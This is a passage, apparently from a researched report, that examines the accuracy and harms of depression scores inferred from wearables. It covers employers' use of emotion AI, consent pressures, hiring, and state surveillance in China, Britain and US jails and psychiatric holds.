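| Beta blockers, taken for the heart or blood pressure | Tiredness and less activity | Slower heart rate, often with more variability |
| Antidepressants | Some raise heart rate and reduce its variability | Some lengthen sleep while mood stays low |

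A small change in one measurement would have kept Ines, the invented accountant, from being flagged. If a beta blocker had raised her RMSSD by 10 milliseconds in her bad week, her score would have been 0.48 instead of 0.52, just below the threshold.

Antidepressants can make someone who has recovered look ill. In a Dutch study of more than 2,000 people, Licht and colleagues concluded in 2008 that depressed participants' lower heart rate variability was mainly due to their medication. A 2010 meta-analysis by Kemp and colleagues also found lower variability in unmedicated patients, so medication is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

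Developers can't simply lower the scores of people with long-term illnesses, because many of them are also depressed. In a 2022 survey in Great Britain cited by the UK National Screening Committee, 16% of all adults reported moderate or severe depressive symptoms, compared with 35% of disabled adults and 59% of adults out of the workforce because of long-term sickness.

Trials often leave these people out. Frank and colleagues excluded patients with poorly controlled medical conditions and those on high doses of beta blockers, because both can cause depressive symptoms. A Danish trial of phone monitoring excluded pregnant patients, according to *Voice analyses using smartphone-based data in patients with bipolar disorder*. Such exclusions make a trial easier to interpret, but the results provide little evidence of how the system would work in an ordinary clinic or workforce.

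Skin colour could matter because most watches measure the pulse with green light, which melanin absorbs. The evidence is mixed. Bent and colleagues tested six devices on 53 people in 2020 and found no significant difference in heart rate accuracy between skin tones, though movement and the choice of device made a large difference. Koerber and colleagues reviewed ten studies in 2022, four of which found lower accuracy on darker skin. These results mostly concern heart rate, which averages over many beats. Heart rate variability depends on the exact timing of each beat, so a signal good enough for measuring heart rate may be too noisy for measuring variability.

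### A false flag and a missed case

Suppose Ines had flu, not depression, in the week she was flagged. Her employer's wellbeing provider sends the flag to a human resources adviser, who asks her manager to keep an eye on her. The manager, meaning well, gives the year-end accounts to a colleague instead. Ines is the last to learn of the flag, when she asks why the accounts went to someone else.

She can say that she had flu, but the score comes without reasons, so she can't check whether flu explains it. Proving she had flu might mean giving her employer a doctor's note, which would reveal more medical information. She can't correct the data, because she did spend nine hours a night in bed and take 5,000 steps a day, and the mistake is in what was inferred from that. If she waits for another week of readings, her score will fall back to 0.08, but her manager could take that as recovery from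 depression.

She could also fill in the PHQ-9 and score 3, and a clinician would probably accept that. But a main reason for using body-based scores is that people may not be honest about their mood, and an operator who believes this has a reason to discount her answer. The table uses Bayes' rule to calculate by how much, starting from the 53% chance that a flag from the detection model is correct. It assumes that 85% of well people, 15% of depressed people who answer honestly, and all depressed people who hide their symptoms score below the questionnaire's cut-off.

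| Share of depressed workers believed to hide it | Estimated chance that Ines is depressed after she scores 3 |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Half | 43% |
| All | 57% |

In the last row, her denial makes the operator slightly more confident that she is depressed. Nothing she says about her mood can lower that confidence, because the operator expects a depressed person to deny being depressed. An interview with a clinician has the same weakness if the operator assumes she would hide her symptoms there too.

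The research gives operators little reason to trust sensor data over people's own answers. Adler and colleagues also tried personalised models, which reached an AUC of 0.68, but assuming that each person's first PHQ-8 result would never change gave an AUC above 0.80. Employees have more reason than study participants to hide their symptoms, but that is a reason to keep their answers from the employer.

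Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues surveyed 395 people in the United States about AI that infers emotions at work. According to an article in The Conversation, 36% said employers might accept incorrect inferences at face value, and 33% were concerned about unjust employment decisions.

A missed case is much harder to notice. Tomas, another invented worker, is depressed and has a PHQ-9 score of 16. He walks 14,000 steps a day at his warehouse job. He spends six hours a night in bed but lies awake for more than an hour of that, so his sleep efficiency is 80%. A beta blocker keeps his RMSSD at 50 milliseconds. The model that flagged Ines gives him a score of 0.01. His short nights lower the score because the model treats only long hours in bed as a warning sign.

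Nobody receives a message about Tomas, so nobody has a reason to ask how he is. If he can see his score, he may decide that he is just tired. If he tells his manager that he is struggling, he has to make his case despite a normal score. False flags can produce complaints, but the operator won't discover an error like this one unless it checks some of the people it did not flag.

### Can monitoring itself make people worse?

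Surveys show that monitored workers feel worse, but not why. California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* (2026) cites a survey in which 56% of electronically monitored workers felt stressed at work, compared with 40% of others. Monitoring is common in warehouses and call centres, where the work may be stressful even without it. These surveys also cover all electronic monitoring, such as keystroke logging, not only systems that estimate mood.

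Monitoring could plausibly cause harm. One participant in the survey by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues expected to spend a lot of energy masking emotions, even when alone in the office. Another, who had several health conditions, expected that knowing they were being analysed would make their mental health worse. These are predictions rather than measured effects.

Randomised trials can separate cause from correlation. In MONARCA I, a Danish trial, some patients with bipolar disorder recorded their symptoms on a phone every day and clinicians received the results, while others used a phone normally. *Reducing the rate and duration of Re-ADMISsions among patients with unipolar disorder* reports that the trial found no overall effect, but that secondary analyses suggested monitored patients had fewer manic symptoms and more persistent depressive ones. Faurholt-Jepsen, Vinberg and colleagues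 (2014) also report these secondary results in *Daily electronic monitoring of subjective and objective measures of illness activity*.

Secondary analyses can turn up chance differences. If the effect is real, it might be because a daily question about mood encourages people to dwell on feeling low, which would not apply to a watch that collects data passively. The German researchers took this possibility seriously enough to monitor both of their groups, so that any effect of monitoring would be the same in each. But in interviews described in *Smartphone-Based Monitoring of Objective and Subjective Data in Affective Disorders*, 16 of 21 patients said that monitoring gave them more insight into their illness.

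There is less evidence on labelling. The USPSTF did not find that screening tended to make people worse, but only one depression screening trial, with 462 new mothers, had set out to measure harms. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care found no trial that measured labelling, stigma or the consequences of a false positive. In all these trials the result went to a clinician or a researcher. A label that reaches a manager could have quite different effects, which no randomised trial seems to have tested.

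One planned trial would randomise patients to a passive-sensing app or no app for six months after discharge, with a PHQ-9 depression questionnaire every month, according to Syfrah's copy of its registry entry. The trial could show whether sensing by itself helps or harms patients who have agreed to it, but not what happens when an employer can see the results.

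## How can an employer's wellbeing tool become a means of control?

Hertel-Fernandez (2024), in *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of nearly 1,300 American workers. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026), 69% reported some form of electronic monitoring, most often of their devices (52%) or by camera (45%), and 40% received their schedules or tasks at least partly from automated tools. Most monitoring at work is not about health, and these figures don't show how many employers monitor mood. But a company whose software already assigns shifts could add a mood score as an input.

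### Products, pilots and patents

Several products that record workers' bodies or movements are already on sale. Ballot Jones collected examples from makers' websites and other public sources for the University of Melbourne paper *Monitoring Employees’ Workplace Performance through AI Workplace Health, Safety and Wellbeing Tools*.

| Product | What it uses | Purpose its maker gives |
|---|---|---|
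| Guardian | Drivers' eye movements | Detecting fatigue and distraction |
| SmartCap | Brain activity (EEG) and location | Preventing accidents caused by fatigue |
| WakeCap | Activity and location on building sites | Tracking the workforce and its effect on profit |
| Readi | Work schedules, demographics and sometimes a sleep survey | Predicting fatigue |
| Muse and Neurable | Brain activity, from a headband or headphones | Improving focus and productivity |
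| Intenseye | Existing security cameras | Spotting hazards and risky posture |

The makers sell these products to manage fatigue, focus, safety or output, not to detect depression. Ballot Jones adds that at least some of them lack comprehensive evidence that they work. Trust for London's *Data on our minds*, a British report on the subject, also covers earbuds that measure stress.

Some employers also use emotion AI, software that infers feelings from faces, voices, text or body signals. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 American workers in 2021 for *Emotion AI at Work* (2023). Six knew that their employers used it: three customer service representatives, a teacher, a healthcare aide and a research associate. Other tools are similar but don't infer feelings. In 2026, Burger King announced a chatbot in cashiers' headsets that tracks whether they say "please" and "thank you", according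 to Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026).

None of these systems is known to produce a depression score, although an employer with recorded calls could download Kintsugi's voice model and try to score them. Roemmich and colleagues quote an industry forecast that half of American employers would use emotion AI to monitor mental wellbeing by 2024.

According to The Irish Times, the office company WeWork developed a prototype that would judge moods using cameras and microphones, but it gave a high score even to an uncomfortable smile, and the project never got past that stage.

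The same article, from August 2026, lists several patents. Microsoft has filed one for recording body language and expressions in meetings, Amazon one for tracking emotions by voice, and Nvidia one for inferring emotions from audio. Meta has patented a wearable that analyses its wearer's emotions from their voice and surroundings. Most patents never become products, so these show what the companies have considered, not what they do to their staff.

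Patents also show that inventors often intend the same system to support employees and to control them. The Conversation reports that applicants have claimed emotion AI could support employees' wellbeing and help decide whom to promote or fire. Boyd and Andalibi (2023) quote one patent's suggestion to use the results for "laying-off underperforming employees".

### What employers hope to gain

Employers can best justify monitoring on safety grounds. A driver who falls asleep can kill someone within seconds, and an alarm might prevent that. One of the workers whom Roemmich and colleagues interviewed supervised a production site with dangerous machinery. She thought detecting fatigue could reduce accidents, but she also feared the software would misread her face.

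David Mendes and colleagues reviewed 60 studies and found that wearables can help detect hazards, but that there is limited evidence of a lasting fall in accidents (described in Nordqvist, *Workplace wearables*, 2026).

Employers also hope to notice burnout early. Researchers at the University of Surrey analysed 74 workplace studies, most of which tracked wellbeing and health-related behaviour (*Organisations may soon monitor staff through wearable devices*, 2025). Sebastiano Massaro, one of the researchers, says wearables can point to rising stress before burnout. The team also found that employees often don't know how organisations use their data. The Center for Data Innovation (2025), a think tank that favours new technology, complains that alarmist framing in a US government report obscured such health benefits.

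Benoit (2026) argues in *AI revolution needed before a crisis in employee health* that annual assessments and voluntary questionnaires miss problems that AI screening could reveal sooner. Benoit runs FacialDx, which sells facial analysis, so Benoit stands to gain from more screening. But Benoit also wants participation to be voluntary and individual results to be kept out of hiring, promotion and discipline.

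The case for fatigue alarms doesn't carry over easily to depression scores. An alarm concerns the next few minutes, the driver can respond by stopping, and the employer has little need to keep the recording. Estimating depression requires storing weeks of data about a person, and a worker flagged as depressed needs help from a clinician rather than a manager.

### From a burnout programme to a staff review

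Function creep is the use of data or a system for purposes beyond the original one, and it can happen without anyone planning it. Suppose the employer of Ines, the invented accountant, offers free watches to prevent burnout and promises to look only at averages. The provider needs individual readings to calculate those averages, so it holds data on each person from the start.

When one team's average gets worse, its manager asks who needs help, and the provider gives names. A planner then takes the people with high scores, including Ines, off late shifts to protect them, and they lose the extra pay. At the annual review, Ines's manager sees that she has worked no late shifts all year and wonders whether she can handle a bigger job. The burnout programme has affected her pay and prospects, although everyone involved meant to protect her.

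Existing technology would make each of these steps easy. Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023) report in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* that researchers have used passive sensing at work to infer mood, job performance and how well someone fits an organisation. Readi's maker advertises that the software can show whether a few workers account for most of the fatigue risk. According to Personnel Today, software that uses such data to manage staff can also compare mood with sickness records.

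Ballot Jones compares the two caps in the table above. Both collect data on workers in similar settings, but SmartCap's maker talks about safety, while WakeCap's maker promises "profit-impacting" data. Ballot Jones infers that SmartCap could probably produce such data too.

Ballot Jones also points to Intenseye, which tells customers in its policy that they may need to add "ensuring occupational health and safety" to the stated purposes of their cameras. Ballot Jones thinks this shows how health can be used to justify wider surveillance. More charitably, the company may have been reminding customers to tell people about a new use of the cameras.

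The paper shows that function creep is possible but doesn't document a case. Ballot Jones acknowledges that a case would be hard to establish. Someone who misses a promotion can't see which screens the manager looked at beforehand.

### When managers see the scores

The interviews by Roemmich and colleagues describe what can happen once managers have emotion scores. From the start, employers in these cases mostly used the software to judge performance or customer service, so the interviews are evidence about how managers use such scores, not about employers repurposing wellbeing data.

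One teacher's employer analysed her voice and face during remote lessons as part of her performance metrics. Managers coached teachers who didn't express themselves "the right way" and warned them that they might not be rehired. At a call centre, one worker's performance review combined video emotion tracking with other data and suggested that the worker was unhappy in the job. Managers then began to doubt whether the worker was capable of doing it.

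The healthcare aide described a pregnant colleague whose employer complained about her negative emotions and her lack of warmth towards patients. The colleague felt forced to reveal her pregnancy to explain them. Her employer told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left. The researchers heard both this story and the call centre one from co-workers, not from the people affected, and they did not interview the employers.

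One of the 15, a manager with no experience of emotion AI, worked for an organisation that had once dismissed a woman without cause. She thought emotion data could help "build a case" against an employee in a similar situation. Inaccurate data could serve this purpose if they looked convincing.

Workers change their behaviour when they know software is assessing them. The teacher learned to control her face and lower her voice so the software wouldn't detect stress or disagreement. One customer service representative received prompts to smile more during calls. She also had to sound upbeat with customers who insulted her for being Black, and she said the monitoring drained her. Sociologists call this emotional labour, the effort of producing or suppressing feelings because a job requires it.

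Masking also makes the scores less accurate. Suppose a developer trains a voice model on volunteers who have no reason to hide how they feel. When used at work, the model would partly measure how well employees hide their feelings. It would miss a depressed employee who can sound cheerful for eight hours, and it might flag a healthy one who is tired of pretending.

### Consent, and what a refusal reveals

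Only one of the six workers with experience of emotion AI said their employer had asked for consent. He worked at the call centre, where workers had to sign a document accepting camera tracking or lose their jobs. He said one co-worker had to leave over it. De Stefano, a law professor, argues that workers in general have little chance of refusing such surveillance without risking their jobs.

An officially optional programme can still put pressure on people. Chowdhary and colleagues held six discussions with 15 people, including managers, lawyers, software developers and union organisers. They asked everyone to imagine Amellio, an app that collects data from a work device and a wearable and gives workers insights into their wellbeing. In this scenario, workers don't have to use the app, but managers encourage them to.

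The researchers counted consent as meaningful only if it was freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. They concluded that unequal power at work makes consent hard to withhold, and that better consent forms alone would not solve this. They also warned that data from reluctant participants are less useful. The sample was small and the app was hypothetical, so the study explains how pressure could work but does not measure how often it occurs. Suh, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), a team that included Microsoft researchers, describe conflicts over data ownership, incentives and power when organisations deploy real wellbeing sensors.

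An employer can also infer something about workers who refuse monitoring. Suppose an employer offers a monitoring programme to 10,000 workers, 8% of whom are depressed, and 30% of the depressed workers refuse, compared with 10% of the others. Of the 1,160 workers who refuse, 240, or about 21%, are depressed.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Share depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 240 | 920 | 21% |
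| Take part | 560 | 8,280 | 6% |

The employer can now treat a refusal as a warning sign without collecting any body data from the person who refused. In this example, a refusal is slightly more informative than a flag from the episode model pooled by Liu and colleagues, which would be right 18% of the time at the same base rate. But about four in five of those who refuse are well, and may just value their privacy or dislike wearing a watch. Some of the MONDY models treated gaps in the data as a warning sign, and an employer could do the same by counting uncharged watches.

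A worker's choice about whether to share a depression score can stop being free once coworkers share theirs. Suppose five workers know their scores would show a 2%, 5%, 8%, 11% and 24% risk of depression, and their employer assumes that anyone who hasn't shared has the average risk of those who haven't. That average starts at 10%, so the three workers below it gain by sharing. The average for the remaining two is then 17.5%, so the worker with an 11% risk gains by sharing too. Without ordering anyone to share, the employer can now infer that the last worker has the highest risk, even if that worker stays silent.

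An employer may be able to estimate a worker's fatigue even if the worker refuses to wear a device. Readi's maker used more than five million anonymised sleep records from shift workers to build software that predicts fatigue from little more than a schedule and basic personal details. The company says this will "keep unions happy" because nobody has to wear anything. If the predictions are accurate, employers can use software built on data from workers who wore devices to assess workers who never agreed to wear one.

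### Who pays for a wrong rejection?

Suppose a company has 10,000 applicants, 8% of whom are depressed, and rejects everyone flagged by a test with a sensitivity of 0.86 and a specificity of 0.65. This case is hypothetical, but software for judging candidates' emotions exists. Imentiv AI, a California start-up mentioned in The Irish Times, offers to read them from faces and voices.

As in the earlier workforce of the same size, the test flags 688 people who are depressed and 3,220 who are not. Of the 6,092 applicants left, 112 are depressed, so the share with depression falls from 8% to 1.8%. The next table compares this result with those at other levels of accuracy. Its figures of 0.52 roughly match the GLOBEM result for new groups of students.

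| Test (sensitivity, specificity) | Well people rejected | Depressed people rejected | Share depressed among those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 8.0% |
| Near chance (0.52, 0.52) | 4,416 | 416 | 7.4% |
| Episode model (0.86, 0.65) | 3,220 | 688 | 1.8% |
| Detection model (0.89, 0.93) | 644 | 712 | 1.0% |
| Perfect test (1, 1) | 0 | 800 | 0% |

A clinic would struggle to use the episode model because staff would have to follow up 3,908 people to find 688 who needed help. The company avoids this work because it sends a rejection and never deals with the person again.

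Suppose the company has 500 vacancies, fills them at random from the remaining applicants, and believes that each depressed employee will cost it $5,000 in lost work. It would expect to hire 40 depressed people without the test and about nine with it. The company would count this as a saving of about $154,000, so the test would pay for itself at any price below about $15 per applicant. Software that analyses interviews the company already records could cost far less. This calculation leaves out the harm to the 3,220 well people who lose their chance of a job, and to the depressed applicants who would have done the work well.

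If the company ranks applicants by skill, rejecting 39% of them for unrelated reasons leaves it fewer good ones to choose from. If skill follows a bell curve and is unrelated to the flags, the average skill of the 500 best applicants falls from 2.06 to 1.85 standard deviations above the mean. That drop might matter to a company looking for rare specialists. A company filling hundreds of similar jobs from a large pool would hardly notice it, so applicants for those jobs face the greater risk.

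The incentive also depends on whether the company believes the test works, and that belief could be wrong. A company using the near-chance test would turn away nearly half its applicants for almost no benefit. It would be unlikely to discover this, because it never sees how the rejected applicants would have done.

Screening errors harm applicants more if many employers buy the same software. Suppose ten employers used different tests with independent errors, and each test had a specificity of 0.65, meaning it wrongly flagged 35% of well people. A well applicant would have about three chances in 100,000 of being rejected by all ten. If the employers all used the same model, and it reacted to something stable such as a naturally flat voice, the same 35% of well applicants would be rejected by all ten. They could be kept out of a whole line of work by a single error that nobody explains to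 them.

### Would a perfect test be acceptable?

In the last row of the table, the system makes no errors, yet all 800 depressed applicants lose their chance of a job. Better accuracy protects people without depression from false flags, but it also exposes depression that people may have good reason to keep private, which makes discrimination harder for them to avoid.

Roemmich and colleagues argue that much of the harm occurs regardless of how accurate the software is. A worker who believes that a camera can read her feelings will hide them even if it can't. The software may well have read the pregnant colleague's mood correctly, and that reading pushed her into disclosing the pregnancy. Another interviewee objected even to being correctly identified as happy, because she didn't think anyone at work needed to know.

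De Stefano reaches a similar conclusion about brain data, arguing that employers should not be able to read workers' minds at all, even with fairer systems. De Stefano compares brain monitoring with lie detectors, which American law already stops most private employers from using.

Separating the results from hiring and discipline, as Benoit proposes, would have prevented the harm to Ines in the burnout example. The proposal rests on the view that misuse causes the harm, not the inference, so a company could measure mood safely if it kept the results away from managers. But workers would have to trust a separation they cannot inspect, run by the organisation with most to gain from breaking it. Those who didn't trust it would go on masking.

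A second objection is that managers have always noticed who seems miserable, and some have helped. But managers see only what a person shows at work, and they usually forget most of it. A watch also records people at night, and its data can remain available for years.

Accuracy still matters even if both arguments are right. A driver needs a fatigue alarm that works, and if only Ines could see her depression score, every improvement in accuracy would help her. But people benefit less from greater accuracy when their employer can do more with their scores.

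### Documented harm and feared harm

The best-known surveys of workers who have experienced such technology are in *Data on our minds* (Moore, Barnard and colleagues, 2024), the British report from the Institute for the Future of Work that also described the stress earbuds. The two surveys covered 380 of these employees. According to Workplace Insight's *Emotion tracking tech in the workplace puts people's wellbeing at risk*, fewer than 10% believed that the technology had improved their health, safety or wellbeing, and around 45% disagreed that it had. Many reported pressure to work faster and meet tighter deadlines.

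The remaining workers, roughly 45%, gave neither answer. The surveys recorded how workers thought the technology had affected them, and had no comparison group of people in similar jobs without it. They are good evidence that few monitored workers notice a benefit, but weaker evidence that the monitoring made anyone ill.

The institute's separate survey of more than 6,000 British workers found that frequent use of AI software, robotics and wearables was correlated with a lower quality of life, Athletech News reports in *Fitness Wearables, AI Linked to Reduced Employee Wellness*. The correlation doesn't show that the technology was the cause, and "wearables" also included GPS devices and smart glasses, so the result isn't specific to health monitoring.

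Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues surveyed 395 Americans about emotion AI at work. Of these, 289 came from a representative sample. The other 106 came from an extra sample of people of colour, trans and nonbinary people, and people living with mental illness, whom the researchers thought more likely to be harmed. Percentages for the whole group therefore may not match those for American workers in general.

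In October 2026, a coalition of research and labour organisations published *Bossware Comes To California*, based partly on first-hand accounts from 25 workers in industries including healthcare, warehousing and hospitality. In an interview for *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026), Víctor Sánchez, who directs one of the organisations, called the secret tracking of workers' emotional states one of the scariest things the coalition had learned about. Sánchez also said the report includes workers who lost their jobs and could not find out whom to appeal to.

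Lansing describes the surveillance as widespread, but 25 accounts can only show that a practice exists, and the coalition campaigns for tighter rules. The dismissals concern workplace surveillance in general, and Lansing doesn't link them to emotion tracking.

The evidence of harm from emotion AI at work comes mainly from workers' own accounts. They describe stress, constantly hiding their emotions, coerced consent, and scores that influenced how managers treated people. These accounts are specific and plausible, but few. No source discussed here documents an employer that used a depression score inferred from passive data to reject, demote or dismiss someone, or that secretly used data from a wellbeing programme against its staff. Those harms remain predictions, based on employers' incentives and how easily they could reuse the data.

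The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such misuse doesn't happen. The Lloyd's Register Foundation (2025) found it difficult to draw firm conclusions about how new technologies affect health and safety at work, partly because employers are sometimes reluctant to share data on their use. Applicants and employees are even less able to report misuse, since they may never learn that a score existed.

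## What have states done with such inferences, and what could they do?

An employer's power over a worker mostly ends with the job, but a state can also detain people, stop their benefits, and take away their children or guns. It is hard to tell whether any state does this yet because of an inferred mood, since public accounts mix documented uses with announced projects and claims that no outsider has checked. A state may also use a system for years without evidence that it works.

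### Brain sensors and party loyalty

In 2018, the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese employers had put brain sensors in the hats and helmets of people working in factories, on trains and in the military. Software scanned the EEG signals for depression, anxiety or rage, according to MIT Technology Review's *With brain-scanning hats, China signals it has no interest in workers’ privacy*. A Ningbo University academic explains in the South China Morning Post's *Chinese companies are watching brain waves* that when the software raises an alarm, managers ask the person to go home for the day or switch to less critical work.

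One user was State Grid Zhejiang Electric Power, a state-owned utility with about 40,000 employees. In the South China Morning Post's *‘Forget the Facebook leak’*, an official in charge of the programme says it has raised profits by about 2 billion yuan ($315 million) since 2014, but refuses to give details.

The use of the headgear is documented, though mainly by the companies' own officials and managers. The claimed profit is unverified and would amount to 50,000 yuan for every employee over about four years, including any who never wore a sensor. MIT Technology Review called the figure "incredibly doubtful" and thought the headgear probably didn't work, because EEG detects little through the skin and the relationship between EEG signals and emotion is unclear.

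There is even less evidence for a 2022 claim about party loyalty. The Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center posted a video about equipment that combined facial expressions, EEG and skin conductance to assess members of the Chinese Communist Party. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty* describes it as a loyalty test. According to Asia Financial, which cites The Times, the equipment measured how attentive members were to "thought and political education", and the institute tried it on 43 party members from its own research team. The institute's posts soon disappeared after a public outcry.

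This claim is unverified, and the reported trial could not have supported it. Members may be bored by a lecture or listen closely to it whether or not they are loyal. To find out how often the equipment detects disloyalty, the researchers would also have needed to test people they knew to be disloyal, and they probably had none on their own team.

### Chinese prisons and police stations

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Party's AI* (2025) collects examples from Chinese state media, procurement papers and official posts. The institute is a think tank funded partly by Australia's defence department.

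| Place or company | What the Chinese sources describe | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Panyu Prison, Guangzhou | A face-recognition roll call flags signs of anger, and a prison psychologist steps in | Documented use, but accuracy unknown |
| A compulsory drug rehabilitation centre, Wuhan | A DeepSeek language model combines files, conversation records and behaviour, and warns of "abnormal emotional fluctuations" | Announced project, described as running |
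| Fujian's prison administration | DeepSeek builds profiles from prisoners' communications, family background and risk reports | Announced project |
| Tipsoft Technology, a vendor | Software scores how dangerous prisoners are and how hard they will be to reform | Unverified claim |

ASPI warns that officials and vendors both have reasons to exaggerate these capabilities, some of which may be propaganda. It also fears that prisons will punish people for showing ordinary feelings. A visit from a psychologist need not be a punishment, but it can lead the prison to treat a complaint as a symptom, for example when a prisoner is angry about a beating that someone should investigate.

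There is less evidence about emotion recognition by the police. ASPI's policing examples mostly involve recognising faces, tracking movements and detecting crowds. In May 2021, the BBC reported that an anonymous software engineer had installed emotion-detecting cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, where the authorities tested them on Uyghurs. The engineer supplied photographs, but no outside inspection has confirmed the claim.

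### British railway stations

Network Rail, the public body that runs Britain's railway infrastructure, tried AI cameras at eight stations, including London Euston and Waterloo, over about two years. Documents obtained by a campaign group indicate that some of the cameras were used to analyse passengers' age, gender and emotions, according to Big Brother Watch's *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024). A Network Rail spokesperson says in The Independent's *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions* that no emotion analysis took place, but confirms that the system sent images to Amazon's Rekognition software to record gender and age range, and says that this part has ended.

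The analysis of age and gender is therefore documented, but accounts differ on whether emotions were also analysed. Both accounts could be partly right. Rekognition can return estimates of age, gender and emotion together, so it may have produced emotion scores that nobody at Network Rail used.

### American soldiers and consumers

The US military has paid for research on passive sensing for years. DARPA's *WASH* describes a programme to assess soldiers' health and readiness continuously from their phones. This was a research project, and depression was not its main target. WPI's *WASH*, for example, looked for brain injuries and infectious diseases.

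Cogito, a Boston company, worked with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on a related app that analyses phone use for signs of distress. The Department of Veterans Affairs has used it to help detect post-traumatic stress disorder, according to Route Fifty's *Warfighter health monitoring via smartphone sensors* (2017). There is less evidence on depression. In *Evaluating the acceptability and feasibility*, a pilot study held by the US military's medical university, researchers tried to predict depression from phone use and typing. Only 15 people installed the study's app, and four of them stopped using it partway through.

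The most ambitious proposal for civilians came from Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary. In June 2025 he told Congress of his vision "that every American is wearing a wearable within four years" (Arias, 2025, *RFK Jr to encourage Americans to use 'wearable' tech*). The proposal included plans for an advertising campaign but no requirement to wear a device. He soon retreated, saying in Axios' *Wearables take center stage in RFK Jr.'s personal health push* (2025) that wearables "are not for everyone" because of cost and privacy, and advising against buying any device without "ironclad" privacy protections.

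Under a more concrete plan, Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, would pay technology companies when patients' health improves, according to Bloomberg Government's *Health Chiefs Plug Medicare Payment Pilot for Wearable Devices* (2025). The plan covers conditions including depression and anxiety, and its first period was due to begin in July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CMS and FDA unveil a digital health pilot for chronic conditions*. Patients would take part as a form of care, but the scheme would also make wearables a routine part of a government programme.

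### Wristbands in American jails

The clearest documented use of body sensors by a state is in American jails, where wristbands made by 4Sight Labs alert staff to medical emergencies. More than 60 jurisdictions had used the company's technology by October 2025 (The Marshall Project, *Can a Biometric Bracelet Stop People From Dying Behind Bars?*, 2025), and the company itself counts about 75 institutions (WYSU, 2026). In July 2026, Pittsburgh's jail announced that it would use the wristbands for people who are in intake, withdrawing from drugs or on suicide watch (Allegheny County, *ACJ Partners with 4Sight Labs to Provide OverWatch Technology*, 2026).

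These devices monitor for physical danger, a use close to monitoring for depression. In 2021, Massachusetts used an earlier 4Sight product to monitor the heart rates of people in solitary confinement, hoping to prevent suicides, according to *Wristwatched* (Dorchester, 2024). Another company, Talitrix, supplied Fulton County, Georgia, with wristbands meant to show where prisoners were gathering and detect signs of stress or exertion, according to Biometric Update's *Plans for 1000 biometric bracelets in US county jail fall apart*. The county bought 1,000, but only about 65 prisoners were wearing one when commissioners checked, and it later cancelled the contract.

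### Powers that an employer lacks

The jails also show how a state can compel people to take part. Prisoners in Florida who refuse a health-monitoring wristband can lose privileges and time off for good behaviour, according to Dorchester. They may therefore spend longer in prison, a more severe penalty than the job loss an employee may face for refusing a watch.

A state can also harm people by relying on a low score. Tomas, the invented warehouse worker, is depressed but scores 0.01. If he became too ill to work and claimed disability benefits, an agency could treat that score as evidence that he was well. He would have to disprove the score while ill and without an income.

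Governments can combine records that an employer would struggle to obtain. Every American state logs who fills prescriptions for controlled drugs, and federal investigators can often search these logs without a judge's approval, using a subpoena they issue themselves, according to Techdirt's *RFK Jr. Wants Your Medical Records* (2026). Seitz and Tahir (2026) report in *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans’ Medical Records* that the US health department under Robert F. Kennedy Jr. is also trying to gather millions of medical records through the state organisations that help hospitals share them, for a project on vaccines and autism, not mood.

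Linked records already influence decisions about families. Since 2016, Allegheny County, whose jail is adopting the wristbands, has used linked county data to score calls to its child-protection hotline from 1 to 20. The data have included records of mental health treatment and time in jail, and staff use the score to help decide whether to investigate. There is no evidence that the county uses wristband data in the score, but the system it would need to do so already exists.

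Combining records can also make a weak inference look strong. At a base rate of 8%, a flag from the detection model pooled by Liu and colleagues gives odds of about 1.1 to 1 that someone is depressed. Suppose 40% of depressed people and 8% of others take antidepressants. A prescription then multiplies the odds by five, raising the probability from 53% to 85%. This assumes the two pieces of evidence are independent, but some antidepressants reduce heart rate variability, so the medicine may have caused the flag. The agency would then be counting the prescription twice, and the person might have recovered months ago.

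### From a flag to a locked ward in California

Suppose Ines, the invented accountant, lives in Los Angeles, and the maker of her watch calls the police whenever its software estimates a high risk of suicide. Facebook has done something similar with text. In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company's efforts to detect suicide risk, which included software that scanned posts, had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people in a year.

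If a watch flags someone as possibly depressed, the police can knock on the person's door to check on them, but the person can decline to open it. To enter without a warrant, the police need an objectively reasonable basis for believing that someone inside is seriously injured or about to be. The US Supreme Court confirmed this standard in *Case v. Montana* in January 2026. The man in that case had threatened suicide on the phone, and an officer who entered his home shot and wounded him. No court appears to have decided whether a flag from a watch, which is much less specific than such a threat, would be enough.

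If the officers do speak to Ines, they can take her into custody for up to 72 hours under section 5150 of California's Welfare and Institutions Code. They need probable cause to believe that a mental disorder makes her a danger to herself or others, or gravely disabled, which broadly means unable to meet her basic needs. Depression alone is not enough. But the officers expect to find someone suicidal, so they may take her anger or tears at midnight as confirmation. They must also consider available information about the history of her disorder, and someone could argue that this includes earlier flags.

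A professional at the hospital has to assess her in person before admitting her, and can send her home instead. If the hospital admits her as a danger to herself, state law bars her from having guns for five years. No court has to approve the ban first, although she can ask for a hearing afterwards. The hospital can also certify her for up to 14 more days of treatment, with a review hearing within four days.

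Someone could correct the mistake at each step, so most false flags would probably lead to nothing more than a visit. But a large system would produce many false flags. Among a million people, the suicide models reviewed by Spittal and colleagues would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 49,995. If the police visited them all and detained 1% of those wrongly flagged, they would detain about 500 people who were not going to die by suicide that year, or 11 for every correct flag. Some of the 500 might still need help, though not necessarily from the police.

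### When the diagnosis serves the state

California's safeguards work only if the officials want to find out whether the person is ill. From the 1960s to the 1980s, Soviet authorities sent many political dissidents to psychiatric hospitals. Psychiatrists diagnosed some of them with "sluggish schizophrenia", which the Moscow psychiatrist Andrei Snezhnevsky and his school had described as a slowly developing form of the illness, sometimes without obvious psychosis. Its supposed signs included stubbornness and ideas about reforming society.

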